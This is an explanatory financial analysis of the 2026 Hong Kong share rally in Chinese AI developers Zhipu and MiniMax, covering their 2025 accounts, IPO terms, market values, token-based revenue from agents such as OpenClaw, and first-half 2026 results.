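# The Spring 2026 Rally in Zhipu and MiniMax Shares

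## What are Zhipu and MiniMax, and what did investors buy in January 2026?

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese companies that develop large language models, AI systems that read and write text and computer code. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, a day apart. In April and May their shares traded at several times the price the first buyers had paid, and each company was at some point worth more than US$40 billion. Their revenue was tiny by comparison. *After tech giants, a new cohort of “AI tigers” finds footing* (Lin, 2026) puts 2025 revenue at about US$106 million for Zhipu and US$79 million for MiniMax.

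### Two companies and their customers

A team from a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in June 2019, according to the broker KGI's *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)* (2026). The company is known abroad as Z.ai. Its filings used the legal name Knowledge Atlas Technology up to mid-2026, and it became Z.AI Co., Ltd. in July 2026, according to HKEX's *Change of Company English Name* (2026). Its series of models is called GLM.

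Zhipu sells these models in two ways, which Bansal (2026) describes in a note for S&P Global. In an on-premise deployment, Zhipu builds a system for one client and installs it in the client's data centre. In a cloud deployment, customers use the model over the internet and pay by subscription or by use. Other firms' software connects to the model through an API (application programming interface). Text is measured in tokens, which are often parts of words, and the bill usually depends on how many tokens go into and come out of the model.

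Organisations that cannot send their data off-site will want on-premise deployment, and Zhipu has many such customers. KGI lists state-owned enterprises, government agencies, financial institutions and research institutes. On-premise work brought in 73.7% of revenue in 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. In the same filing's breakdown by product, half of revenue came from general-purpose models for enterprises and 22.9% from enterprise agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Nearly all the rest, 26.3%, came from "open platform and API", which is the same as the cloud business.

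That cloud business serves different customers, largely programmers. Its best-known product is the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for writing software with Zhipu's models, which had more than 242,000 paying developers by the time of the results. The plan was cheap at first. Xu's *MiniMax and Zhipu’s stellar Hong Kong IPOs supercharge China’s AI ambitions* reported a monthly fee of 20 yuan, about US$3.

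Yan Junjie, Yang Bin and Zhou Yucong founded MiniMax in 2022, according to Caproasia (2026), and Yan still runs it from Shanghai. MiniMax started with consumer products. In Talkie and Xingye, users talk with AI characters, and Hailuo AI turns a written description into a video. These products run on MiniMax's models for text (the M2 series), video, speech and music. Consumer products made up 67.2% of revenue in 2025, and 73% of all revenue came from outside mainland China, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The company also reports 236 million users, but that figure includes everyone it has ever served, so it gives little idea of how many people now use the products or pay for them.

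So a buyer of Zhipu was betting mostly on the budgets of Chinese institutions, and a buyer of MiniMax mostly on foreign consumers. But the two companies started out almost the same size in the business that excited investors in the spring, where customers pay for tokens. MiniMax's developer platform and other enterprise services earned US$26.0 million in 2025, while Zhipu's cloud business earned RMB190.4 million, or about US$28 million at the exchange rate Lin uses.

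The two companies also share backers, including Tencent. Alibaba held 12.52% of MiniMax after the offering and develops models that compete with MiniMax's. According to Lin, MiniMax bought US$54.9 million of services from Alibaba in the first nine months of 2025, a large sum for a company with US$79 million of revenue in the whole year.

### The accounts for 2025

Neither company had published its 2025 accounts when the shares went on sale, so the latest full-year results available to buyers were for 2024, when Zhipu had revenue of RMB312.4 million and MiniMax had US$30.5 million. Both companies later published audited 2025 figures in their filings.

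| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | RMB724.3 million | US$79.0 million |
| Growth on 2024 | 131.9% | 158.9% |
| Largest business | On-premise, 73.7% | Consumer products, 67.2% |
| Cloud, API and other enterprise services | 26.3% | 32.8% |
| Gross margin (2024 in brackets) | 41.0% (56.3%) | 25.4% (12.2%) |
| Research and development | RMB3,180 million | US$252.8 million |
| Net loss | RMB4,718 million | US$1,872 million |
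| Adjusted loss | RMB3,182 million | US$250.9 million |

Both companies grew fast, and the growth continued. MiniMax took in US$116.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as the computing power that runs the models. Zhipu's looks healthier than MiniMax's, but it fell by 15 percentage points in a year. One reason is that on-premise projects took more staff and effort to deliver, which cut their margin from 66.0% to 48.8%. The other is that the cloud business, which grew fastest and had the lowest margin, made up more of Zhipu's revenue. Cloud revenue almost quadrupled, and its margin was only 18.9%, up from 3.3% in 2024. An investor who valued Zhipu for its growth in tokens had to assume that the cloud margin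 would keep rising.

Research and development was by far the largest expense at both companies. Zhipu spent RMB4.39 on it for every yuan of revenue, and MiniMax spent US$3.20 for every dollar. Most of Zhipu's R&D spending went on computing power. KGI, using figures from the bank UBS, puts the cost of training models at RMB2.16 billion.

Of MiniMax's US$1.87 billion net loss in 2025, US$1.59 billion came from revaluing instruments such as its preferred shares, not from running the business. MiniMax had financed itself before the listing by selling these shares. Because holders had a right to redeem them for money, MiniMax had to book them as debt at their current value. As investors put a higher value on the company, the debt grew, and MiniMax had to report the increase as a loss, although no cash left the company. By the end of 2025 this debt stood at US$3.6 billion. On listing, the preferred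 shares turned into ordinary shares and the debt disappeared.

MiniMax's adjusted loss excludes this revaluation loss, share-based pay and the costs of the listing (MiniMax, 2026). Zhipu makes equivalent adjustments, but the revaluation has less effect on its results (RMB937 million), so its net and adjusted losses are closer together.

The adjusted loss is the better guide to how much cash the businesses use, but it somewhat understates their losses because it excludes share-based pay. This pay uses no cash, but it gives staff part of the company at the other shareholders' expense. At Zhipu, it jumped from RMB24 million to RMB558 million in 2025. KGI's "net loss" figures of about US$0.47 billion for Zhipu and US$0.25 billion for MiniMax are actually adjusted losses.

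At that rate of loss, Zhipu needed money soon. Its RMB2.26 billion in cash at the end of 2025 would have lasted about eight and a half months, though it also had RMB5.2 billion of unused bank facilities. MiniMax had US$1.05 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough for about four years. The comparison is rough because an accounting loss is not the same as cash spent, and both companies planned to spend more.

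### The offerings

An invented company may help explain the stock market terms used below. Suppose it has 100 million shares and raises HK$100 million by selling 10 million of them to new investors at an issue price of HK$10. Its market value, the share price multiplied by the total number of shares, is HK$1 billion. Of the 10 million new shares, 6 million go to cornerstone investors, who get a guaranteed allotment in return for accepting a lock-up, a period, usually six months, when they may not sell. The founders and early backers also accept a lock-up. The remaining 4 million shares are the free float, which the public can trade.

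Now buyers bid the price up to HK$50. Market value rises to HK$5 billion, although the shares that can change hands are worth only HK$200 million. If the company had revenue of HK$50 million last year, its price-to-sales ratio (market value divided by a year's revenue) has gone from 20 to 100. Management may prefer to cite annual recurring revenue, or ARR, which is a recent month's recurring income multiplied by twelve. If that month brought in HK$10 million, ARR is HK$120 million, and the company's market value is only about 42 times ARR. Nobody audits ARR, and it assumes that customers will keep paying at the latest month's rate for a year. The figures of more than US$250 million that circulated for both companies in spring 2026, for instance in 虎嗅网's *两大AI“妖股”，杀回A 股* (2026), were ARR, so they are not directly comparable with the accounts above.

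Lin gives the offering prices and the shares sold, and 虎嗅网 gives the level of retail demand. Wang (2026) reports Zhipu's first-day results in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, and Yu reports MiniMax's in *MiniMax shares double in Hong Kong debut after US$619m IPO*.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 8 January 2026 | 9 January 2026 |
| Issue price | HK$116.20 | HK$165 |
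| Shares sold | 37.4 million | 29.2 million |
| Money raised | HK$4.35 billion | HK$4.82 billion |
| Retail oversubscription | 1,159 times | 1,837 times |
| Market value at the issue price | HK$51.2 billion | about HK$51 billion |
| First-day close | HK$131.50 (up 13.2%) | about HK$345 (up 109%) |
| Market value at that close | HK$57.9 billion | about HK$107 billion |

The values for MiniMax are based on a total of about 309 million shares, because *跻身“万亿俱乐部”* (可 and 陈, 2026) puts the cornerstone investors' 16.5 million shares at 5.34% of the total.

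The offerings valued the two companies almost identically, at about US$6.5 billion each. That was about 62 times 2025 revenue for Zhipu and 82 times for MiniMax. By the close of each company's first day of trading, the multiples had risen to about 70 and 172, and MiniMax, which had less revenue, was worth nearly twice as much as Zhipu.

Zhipu's debut was shakier than its 13% gain suggests. In Hong Kong, a bank may buy shares in the market for a few weeks after a listing to support the price. Zhipu disclosed in February that its bank, China International Capital Corporation, had bought 722,600 shares at HK$116.10 to HK$116.20 on 8 January, the first day of trading. Some holders therefore sold at or just below the issue price that day. The bank did not need to buy again. On 4 February the underwriters exercised an option on another 5.6 million shares at the issue price, for investors who had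 agreed to wait for delivery. This brought the total raised to HK$5.0 billion.

MiniMax met stronger demand from the start. It offered 25.4 million shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each, then sold them at HK$165 and enlarged the offer by 15%. The oversubscription of 1,837 times is less impressive than it seems, because it covers only the 1.27 million shares, worth about HK$209 million, that MiniMax initially set aside for the Hong Kong public. Much of the demand was also funded by loans from brokers. Two days before trading began, KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times* counted HK$253.3 billion of these margin orders. Investors who expect to receive only a small fraction of their order also have reason to ask for more shares than they want.

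The cornerstone investors' money is better evidence of conviction because they could not sell straight away. Fourteen of them, including Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, put HK$2.72 billion into MiniMax and agreed not to sell until 8 July 2026. They bought more than half of the shares offered, which is one reason the free float was so small.

Zhipu's investors bought H shares, the Hong Kong-listed shares of a mainland Chinese company. Another 51% of Zhipu's shares were unlisted, but the market value of HK$57.9 billion counts them at the same price as the rest. MiniMax's investors bought Class A shares in a Cayman Islands company where a second class of share carries extra votes, so they got a claim on future profits but little say in how the company was run. The exchange did not yet class MiniMax as a commercial company, because its 2024 revenue of about HK$239 million was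 below the HK$250 million threshold in the exchange's rules for technology companies. The exchange reclassified it after the 2025 results came out, according to MiniMax's notice to shareholders, *The Stock Exchange’s Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* (2026).

Press reports usually give the later gains as percentages of the issue price. Large percentages are easy to misread because the gain is added to the original price, so a share that is up 100% has doubled. A gain of 400% means five times the issue price, or HK$825 for MiniMax, and a gain of 900% means ten times, or HK$1,162 for Zhipu. 虎嗅网 reported gains of 1,273% for Zhipu and 409% for MiniMax at the close on 29 May, which put the shares at 13.7 and 5.1 times what buyers had paid in January.

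## How far did the shares rise, and when was each company worth $40 billion?

On 29 May 2026, Zhipu shares closed at HK$1,595 and MiniMax shares at about HK$840. Zhipu did most of its rising after mid-March, while MiniMax peaked in March and had lost half its value by 21 May. Whether each company was worth more than US$40 billion, as summaries of the rally commonly say, depends on the date.

### The share price that makes $40 billion

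Zhipu had 445,843,090 shares after its underwriters exercised their option in February, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology. MiniMax had 313,635,308 shares, which etnet (2026) splits into 232.5 million Class A and 81.1 million Class B. A Public Technologies (2026) news brief on a MiniMax exchange filing gives the same Class A figure for 30 June.

At HK$7.83 to the US dollar, $40 billion is HK$313.2 billion. Dividing by the number of shares gives the price at which each company reaches it:

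- Zhipu: HK$313.2 billion ÷ 445.8 million = about HK$702
- MiniMax: HK$313.2 billion ÷ 313.6 million = about HK$999

The Hong Kong dollar trades between 7.75 and 7.85 to the US dollar, so the choice of exchange rate changes these prices by only about 1%.

On these share counts, both companies were worth about $6.6 billion at the issue price, so each passes $40 billion after a gain of roughly 505%. Readers can use the same starting value to check any gain quoted in the press. For example, a 900% gain puts Zhipu at about $66 billion, and a 400% gain puts MiniMax at about $33 billion.

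Some data sites show slightly lower values for MiniMax because they count only 309.26 million shares. Simply Wall St's *MiniMax Group Inc. Company Information* (2026), for example, valued the company at HK$352.9 billion on 12 March, while the full count gives HK$357.9 billion at the same share price. The missing 4.4 million shares are 15% of the 29.2 million sold in the offering, the usual size of an underwriters' option to sell extra shares.

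### Zhipu, February to May

The February price below comes from Zhipu's own filing, and the March prices come from Google Finance's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd*. The only figure for 12 April is a percentage from Gordon's *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (2026). Lin gives the 20 April close, and Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026) covers late April. The closes at the end of May also come from Stock Analysis, and the record price from Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026). All market values use the full share count and an exchange rate of HK$7.83 to the dollar.

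| Date (2026) | Share price, HK$ | Gain over issue price | Market value, HK$ billion | Market value, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 246.40, intraday | 112% | 110 | 14.0 |
| Highest up to 12 March | 725, intraday | 524% | 323 | 41.3 |
| 11 March | 609.50, close | 425% | 272 | 34.7 |
| 12 March | 555.50, close | 378% | 248 | 31.6 |
| About 12 April | above 778 | over 570% | over 347 | over 44 |
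| 20 April | 975, close | 739% | 435 | 55.5 |
| Highest up to 28 April | 1,078, intraday | 828% | 481 | 61.4 |
| 28 April | 800, close | 588% | 357 | 45.6 |
| 28 May | 1,618, close | 1,292% | 721 | 92.1 |
| 29 May | 1,993, intraday | 1,615% | 889 | 113.5 |
| 29 May | 1,595, close | 1,273% | 711 | 90.8 |

Zhipu's share price had already doubled before the spring. The bank that bought shares at about HK$116 on the first day of trading to support the price had resold them all by 2 February, for HK$190.70 to HK$262 each.

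The next big jump came on 20 February, when Hong Kong reopened after the Lunar New Year and Zhipu rose as much as 25% and MiniMax as much as 16%. Cha's *Chinese AI start-ups surge after holiday in rotation from Big Tech* attributed the move to investors leaving large technology companies for companies that work only on AI. Both shares more than doubled over the month, helped by new models, according to Business Standard's *China defies global 'AI scare trade' as investors chase winners*. Sometime before mid-March, Zhipu reached HK$725, which valued it at just over $40 billion for the first time. By the close on 12 March, it had fallen 23% from that high.

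Zhipu published its 2025 results on 31 March, and by about 12 April the company was again worth more than $40 billion. It was worth more than that at every dated price afterwards, even at the HK$800 close on 28 April, which was 26% below April's highest price. The shares then doubled in the month to 28 May.

The most widely quoted figure for Zhipu's record is an intraday peak. Caixin reported that the shares reached HK$1,993, giving the company a market value of more than HK$880 billion, or $112 billion. It dated the peak to Thursday 28 May, but Friday is more likely because HK$1,993 is 23% above Thursday's close, which matches the peak gain that Chinese media reported for Friday. By the end of Friday's trading, the shares had fallen 20% from the peak and were slightly down on the day. Zhipu had gained and lost about $23 billion of market value in one session, more than two thirds of MiniMax's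 total market value.

### MiniMax, March to May

For MiniMax, Stock Analysis' *MiniMax Group Inc. (HKG:0100)* (2026) gives the 9 March close and that day's rise, from which the 6 March close is calculated. The 12 March price is Simply Wall St's market value divided by its share count. etnet reported the 18 March price during trading, along with the gain used to calculate the 17 March close. Stock Analysis also gives the mid-April closes and the highest price, and Gordon and Lin are again the sources for 12 and 20 April. The May prices come from Google Finance's *MiniMax Group Inc*, except for the 29th, which is calculated from the 409% gain reported by 虎嗅网.

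| Date (2026) | Share price, HK$ | Gain over issue price | Market value, HK$ billion | Market value, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 805.50, close | 388% | 253 | 32.3 |
| 9 March | 997, close | 504% | 313 | 39.9 |
| About 12 March | about 1,141 | 592% | 358 | 45.7 |
| 17 March | about 1,033, close | 526% | 324 | 41.4 |
| 18 March | 1,326, intraday | 704% | 416 | 53.1 |
| Highest up to 22 May | 1,330, intraday | 706% | 417 | 53.3 |
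| About 12 April | above 940 | over 470% | over 295 | about 38 |
| 16 April | 900.50, close | 446% | 282 | 36.1 |
| 17 April | 859, close | 421% | 269 | 34.4 |
| 20 April | 911.50, close | 452% | 286 | 36.5 |
| 21 May | 663, close | 302% | 208 | 26.6 |
| 22 May | 681.50, intraday | 313% | 214 | 27.3 |
| 29 May | about 840, close | 409% | 263 | 33.6 |

MiniMax gained 24% on 9 March and closed within HK$2 of the share price that would value it at $40 billion. Whether it reached that value that day depends on the exchange rate used, but it was clearly worth more than $40 billion on 10 March, when etnet recorded a block trade (a single large sale) at about HK$1,260 a share. The price was already very unstable. On 11 March, two blocks of about 20,000 shares sold less than three hours apart, at roughly HK$1,230 and then roughly HK$1,090 a share.

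MiniMax's shares peaked a week later. On the afternoon of 18 March they were up 28% and had touched HK$1,328, a record at the time. The HK$1,330 later given as their highest price is so close that they probably reached it the same afternoon. Wallstreetcn's *智谱万亿，该重估MiniMax了* mentions that MiniMax was once worth more than HK$400 billion. That requires a share price of at least HK$1,275, which fits these days in March.

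All the April and May prices in the table are below HK$999. The lowest, on 21 May, is half the March high. MiniMax shares then rose 27% in just over a week. The securities regulator's announcement of MiniMax's plan for a second listing in mainland China did not cause this rise, because it came afterwards, on Saturday 30 May. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* put the company's value at HK$263.5 billion, or $33.6 billion, which agrees with the 29 May close.

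The gain over the issue price also overstates how well MiniMax did relative to Zhipu for investors who bought in the market. Zhipu traded at its issue price on the first day, so anyone could have bought at that price. MiniMax never traded below HK$220, according to Google Finance, so only investors who received shares in the offering could have made 409%. From the first day's close to 29 May, MiniMax rose about 143% and Zhipu about 1,113%.

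### Where the $40 billion claim came from

The $40 billion claim was circulating by 20 April. Yahoo Finance's *China AI Startups Surge Up To 750% As Token Demand* reported that MiniMax and Zhipu "have reached valuations exceeding $40 billion" and had overtaken older companies such as the search engine Baidu and the video platform Kuaishou. MEXC's *China’s Cheap AI Boom Creates New Stock Market Winners Amid Token Surge* (2026), a version of the story on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, credits Bloomberg. The original was probably an article that Yahoo also carried under the headline "AI's Token Economy Revolution Creates New China Tech Winners".

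The figures probably date from around 20 April, because the 750% rise in the headline corresponds to a Zhipu share price of HK$988, just above that day's close of HK$975. At that price Zhipu was worth about $56 billion, so "exceeding $40 billion" was true of Zhipu and understated its value. But MiniMax was still below $40 billion. It was worth $34.4 billion at the close on Friday 17 April and $36.5 billion at the close on Monday 20 April.

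So the sentence is correct only if "have reached" means "have at some point reached". In that sense it had been true since about 10 to 12 March, by which time both companies had passed $40 billion at least once. Gordon was more careful a week before the Yahoo story, saying that MiniMax had "briefly" been worth more than Baidu.

Zhipu and MiniMax were never both worth more than $40 billion on the dates with a price for each. Around 12 March MiniMax was worth about $46 billion and Zhipu $32 billion. A month later Zhipu was worth more than $44 billion and MiniMax about $38 billion. Both may well have been above $40 billion for a few days in between, after Zhipu had climbed back over that level and before MiniMax fell below it. By 29 May Zhipu was worth $91 billion and MiniMax $34 billion, so an investor could learn very little about either company from a single figure for the two.

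### The wider market

The Hang Seng Tech Index, which follows 30 large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, fell over the same months, so a general boom in Hong Kong technology shares cannot explain the rally. Cha's account of 20 February suggests that the fall and the rally were connected, since some of the money going into Zhipu and MiniMax came out of the big companies that dominate the index.

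The two stocks were also popular partly because few other developers of large language models were listed, according to Business Standard. It quoted Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, who argued that Chinese developers have an advantage because foreign models can barely enter the Chinese market. That argument is reasonable for Zhipu, which has state-owned and institutional customers, but weak for MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad and has to compete with foreign models there.

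General enthusiasm for Chinese AI explains February, when both shares rose together, much better than it explains the rest of the spring. From 12 March to 29 May, Zhipu's shares nearly tripled, while MiniMax's fell by about a quarter.

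## How did rising token use turn into revenue?

The argument for buying Zhipu and MiniMax shares in spring 2026 was that AI agents use far more tokens than chatbots, and customers pay for tokens. Revenue rose very quickly, according to the accounts published in August 2026. But it grew less than one would expect from the figures for use and price, and most of it went to computing costs.

### Why agents use so many tokens

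A language model keeps no memory between calls, so a program using it to continue a piece of work has to send the instructions, the relevant files and a record of what has happened so far each time. In a chat, the total amount of text sent grows slowly because a person asks a few questions and stops. An agent keeps going by itself. To fix a software bug, it reads the code, edits a file, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again, and each step needs at least one call to the model.

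Suppose the instructions and code come to 4,000 tokens. At each step the model writes 200 tokens and the tool it uses returns 800, so each call is 1,000 tokens longer than the one before. Over 20 steps, the agent uses:

- Instructions and code, sent 20 times: 20 × 4,000 = 80,000 tokens
- Earlier steps, sent again with every later call: 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 190,000 tokens
- Text the model writes: 20 × 200 = 4,000 tokens

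The total is 274,000 tokens, although the job involved only about 24,000 tokens of distinct text. If the tests keep failing and the agent needs 40 steps instead of 20, the total is 948,000 tokens, about three and a half times as many.

A simple question and answer takes about 300 tokens, according to *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势* (张 and 陈, 2026), a report from the broker Guosen Securities. The 20-step agent therefore uses about 900 times as many. Published estimates vary widely. 张 and 陈 cite measurements by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, in which one agent used 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a group of agents used 15 times as many. In Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026), the engineer Zheng Weimin estimates a multiple of 10 to 1,000 for a task such as planning a three-day business trip. 虎嗅网 mentions millions or even tens of millions of tokens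 for one complex task. The estimates probably differ mostly because the tasks differ in length, so no single multiple is much use for forecasting revenue.

Model companies also earn less per token from repeated text than from new text. They usually store the results of processing text they have just received, and charge a lower "cache" price when the customer sends it again. In the example above, about 90% of the tokens are repeats.

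### The OpenClaw craze

The agent investors had in mind was OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own devices and connect to a model of their choice. Chinese users nicknamed it "the lobster". It collected more stars, a kind of bookmark, than any other open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to 张 and 陈. Gordon describes Chinese technology companies holding workshops to help people install it. In March, Tencent let the more than one billion users of its messaging service WeChat give OpenClaw tasks from inside the app. The authorities in Beijing warned about security weaknesses in agents built on it.

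OpenClaw needs a model to run on, so its popularity created customers for companies that sell tokens. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, recommended MiniMax's models on social media in January. Their main attraction was their low price. 张 and 陈 report that $10,000 would keep four agents running on MiniMax's M2.5 model for a year, which means each agent brings in only $2,500. MiniMax would need 40,000 agents running continuously to make $100 million a year in revenue.

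In March, Zhipu released GLM-5-Turbo, a model trained specifically for OpenClaw tasks. It also released AutoClaw, a tool that made OpenClaw easier to install, and offered to send staff to install OpenClaw for companies and government bodies.

Some of the early users were already leaving by late March, according to *小龍蝦/Openclaw 帶動 Token 消耗量攀升；中系模型 MiniMax/GLM 重要性亦因此提高* (2026), a report from the broker KGI (凱基證券). KGI still expected agents to spread because Anthropic, Microsoft and others were quickly releasing similar products. The next few months supported that view. By the summer, Zhipu's largest source of revenue was coding, which, like agent use, involves many calls, long files and repeated tests.

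### What the usage figures measure

Much of the coverage used figures from China's National Data Administration, the government's data regulator, and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one API.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed in China | 100 billion a day, early 2024 | 140 trillion a day, March 2026 |
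| Tokens processed through OpenRouter | 5.8 trillion a week, December 2025 | 23 trillion a week, late March 2026 |
| Leading Chinese models' share of OpenRouter | 5%, April 2025 | 32%, March 2026 |

China's daily token use grew 1,400-fold in about two years, but most of that growth came before Zhipu and MiniMax listed. It had reached 100 trillion tokens by the end of 2025, according to Global Times, so it rose only 40% in the following three months.

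Most of these tokens also belonged to much larger companies. 张 and 陈 put ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at 120 trillion a day in March. That was 57 trillion more than in December, a larger increase than in the national total, so the two figures probably do not cover the same use. Even so, they imply that Zhipu and MiniMax had only a small share. Many of the tokens probably earned nothing directly, because people used them in free chatbots such as ByteDance's Doubao.

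Tokens are a poor unit for adding up sales, although Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, called them "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand". A 15-second video takes about 309,000 tokens, the same as a thousand simple questions.

About 47% of OpenRouter's users are in the United States, so it is closer to the market where the two companies compete, especially MiniMax. OpenRouter's weekly volume quadrupled between December and late March. GMT8 Press' *Morgan Stanley raises MiniMax (00100) target price* (2026) reports the rise in the Chinese share shown above and a fall in the leading American models' share from 58% to 19%.

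But OpenRouter handles only 23 trillion tokens a week, equivalent to about 2% of the Chinese total. Chinese models' share of tokens also overstates their share of revenue, because the models are so cheap. MiniMax charged $0.30 per million input tokens and Anthropic charged $3, so Anthropic could earn the same from a tenth of the volume.

MiniMax's traffic on OpenRouter was worth roughly $41 million a year. On 18 March MiniMax had 11.3% of the platform's tokens, or about 2.6 trillion a week, which comes to about $780,000 a week at the input price of $0.30 per million. The higher price of output ($1.20 per million) would raise this estimate, and cache discounts would lower it. MiniMax's annual recurring revenue (ARR) was more than $150 million at the time, so most of its revenue probably came from outside OpenRouter.

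Anonymous test versions can inflate the volumes too, because companies usually give them away. In August, Zhipu anonymously put a new model on OpenRouter and a second platform under the name Ox-Alpha. Customers used more than 62 trillion tokens of it in six days.

### What the companies reported

When Zhipu published its 2025 results on 31 March, it said that it had raised API prices by 83% since the end of 2025, that call volume had still grown by 400%, and that ARR was about $250 million. GMT8 Press' *CICC* (2026), a summary of a report by the investment bank CICC, gives the ARR as RMB1.7 billion, 60 times as much as a year earlier. That works out to about RMB142 million in revenue for the cloud business in March, three quarters of its revenue for all of 2025.

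MiniMax's ARR passed $150 million in February and $300 million by late May, equivalent to $12.5 million and $25 million a month. Daily token use of its M2 text models rose more than sixfold between December and February, according to 张 and 陈, but February's income was only about twice the monthly average for 2025. Income grew more slowly partly because MiniMax still earned much of its money from consumer products, whose sales do not follow the use of its text models.

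| 2026 | Zhipu, ARR | MiniMax, ARR |
|---|---|---|
| February | about $100 million | over $150 million |
| March | about $250 million | |
| Late May | | over $300 million |
| Early July | $1.0 billion | |
| August | $1.6 billion | over $800 million |

Zhipu's February figure is approximate and comes from 钛媒体's *5个月10倍*, which reported in July that Zhipu had taken about five months to go from $100 million to $1 billion. The August figures come from 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) and *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026).

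The two columns are not quite comparable because Zhipu's ARR covers only its cloud platform, while MiniMax's includes consumer products. Consumer products made up about 20% of MiniMax's August figure, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026).

### Did Zhipu's income rise nine times?

If customers had bought the same mix of products as before, a 400% rise in calls and an 83% rise in price would have made Zhipu's API income 5 × 1.83 = 9.15 times as high.

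Zhipu's average income per token seems to have risen by less than 83%. 张 and 陈 report that its ARR had grown by 6.4 times since the start of the year, to 7.4 times its starting level, while customers' paid token use had grown by 4 times. If token use therefore reached five times its starting level, average income per token rose by 48%. Chinese reports often use the same wording for growth "by" and "to" a multiple, so token use may instead have risen to four times its starting level. That would fit an 83% rise in income per token, because 1.83 × 4 is 7.3, but the 400% figure would then overstate the growth in token use. In either case, nine times the starting level is too high for ARR.

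There are several reasons why income can grow more slowly than price and volume suggest:

- **Subscriptions.** Subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan pay a fixed fee, so they can use more tokens, up to a limit, without paying more. Zhipu raised the plan's prices by 30% or more in February, which may be much less than the 83% rise for the API.
- **Cheaper models.** If one token in five had moved to a model at a tenth of the price, income would have risen 7.5 times, not 9.15 times. Zhipu launched a model with roughly that discount, GLM-5.3-Flash, in August.
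- **Discounts.** Large customers can usually negotiate. By the end of August, daily use by Zhipu's ten largest customers had grown 98 times since January, against about 40 times for the whole platform, so a growing share of the tokens went to the buyers with the most bargaining power.
- **Calls of different length and content.** A call may contain 300 tokens or 30,000. GLM-5 cost $1.00 per million tokens of input and $3.20 per million of output, and agents mostly use input, much of it repeated.

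The mix can also raise revenue, for example when customers switch to a newer, more expensive model. Zhipu's average API selling price had risen 101% by the end of August, but 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) points out that an average can double without list prices doubling.

MiniMax relied more on volume. Morgan Stanley expected it to raise prices significantly when it launched its M3 model, but MiniMax kept the prices of the M2 series, according to 财经网's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026).

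### What the half-year accounts confirmed

The accounts for January to June are the best test of the spring's figures, although neither company's accounts are audited. Ernst & Young reviewed MiniMax's, which is a lighter check than an audit. The figures below come from MiniMax and from Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*, except for Zhipu's cost of sales, which comes from *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026).

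| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB953.9 million | $116.6 million |
| Growth on first half of 2025 | 399.7% | 283.1% |
| Open platform, API and similar services | RMB825.2 million | $73.9 million |
| Share of revenue | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Cost of sales | RMB702 million | $95.8 million |
| Gross margin (first half of 2025 in brackets) | 26.4% (50.0%) | 17.9% (12.1%) |
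| Research and development | RMB2,131 million | $296.9 million |
| Adjusted loss | RMB1,964 million | $293.0 million |

The revenue growth came from the business that had excited investors. Zhipu's API revenue was 28 times its level a year earlier, while its on-premise revenue fell by 20.5%. MiniMax's platform revenue was eight times its level a year earlier and overtook revenue from its consumer products.

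Zhipu's March ARR is also consistent with its first-half results. Six months at March's rate would have brought in RMB850 million, and the actual figure for January to June was RMB825 million. January and February were much weaker than March, so April to June must have been stronger than March on average.

The $1 billion ARR that Zhipu reported for early July is harder to match with the accounts. It implies revenue of about RMB560 million a month. But if March, April and May brought in at least RMB142 million each, only about RMB400 million remains for January, February and June together, so June's revenue cannot have been running at $1 billion a year. Sales may have jumped at the very end of June or in early July, after GLM-5.2's release in mid-June, or ARR may include money that the accounts do not yet count as revenue, such as subscriptions paid in advance.

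MiniMax's figures are easier to match. If its monthly revenue was $12.5 million through March, then rose steadily to $25 million in May and stayed there in June, the half-year total would be about $106 million, a little less than it reported. MiniMax had not yet collected all of this money, and customers owed it $39.1 million at the end of June, up from $10.7 million in December.

These accounts do not cover the August ARR figures. Zhipu's ARR of $1.6 billion implies about RMB900 million in a single month, almost as much as its revenue for the whole first half. Use again grew faster than income. Zhipu reported that token volume had grown more than 40 times since January and that the average API price had doubled, which together would mean more than 80 times the income. But $1.6 billion is only about 57 times what the cloud business earned in 2025, and the increase since January was probably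 smaller, because the business was probably already earning more by then than its 2025 average. 虎嗅网 adds that the growth will last only if customers stay and revenue does not depend too heavily on a few of them.

### What the tokens cost to produce

Zhipu's cost of sales rose more than sevenfold in a year, mainly because it bought more computing services. Its API gross margin still rose from −0.4% in the first half of 2025 to 24.6%. The margin for all of 2025 was 18.9%. As in 2025, Zhipu's overall margin fell because lower-margin API work made up more of its revenue and the on-premise margin dropped, this time from 59.1% to 37.9%.

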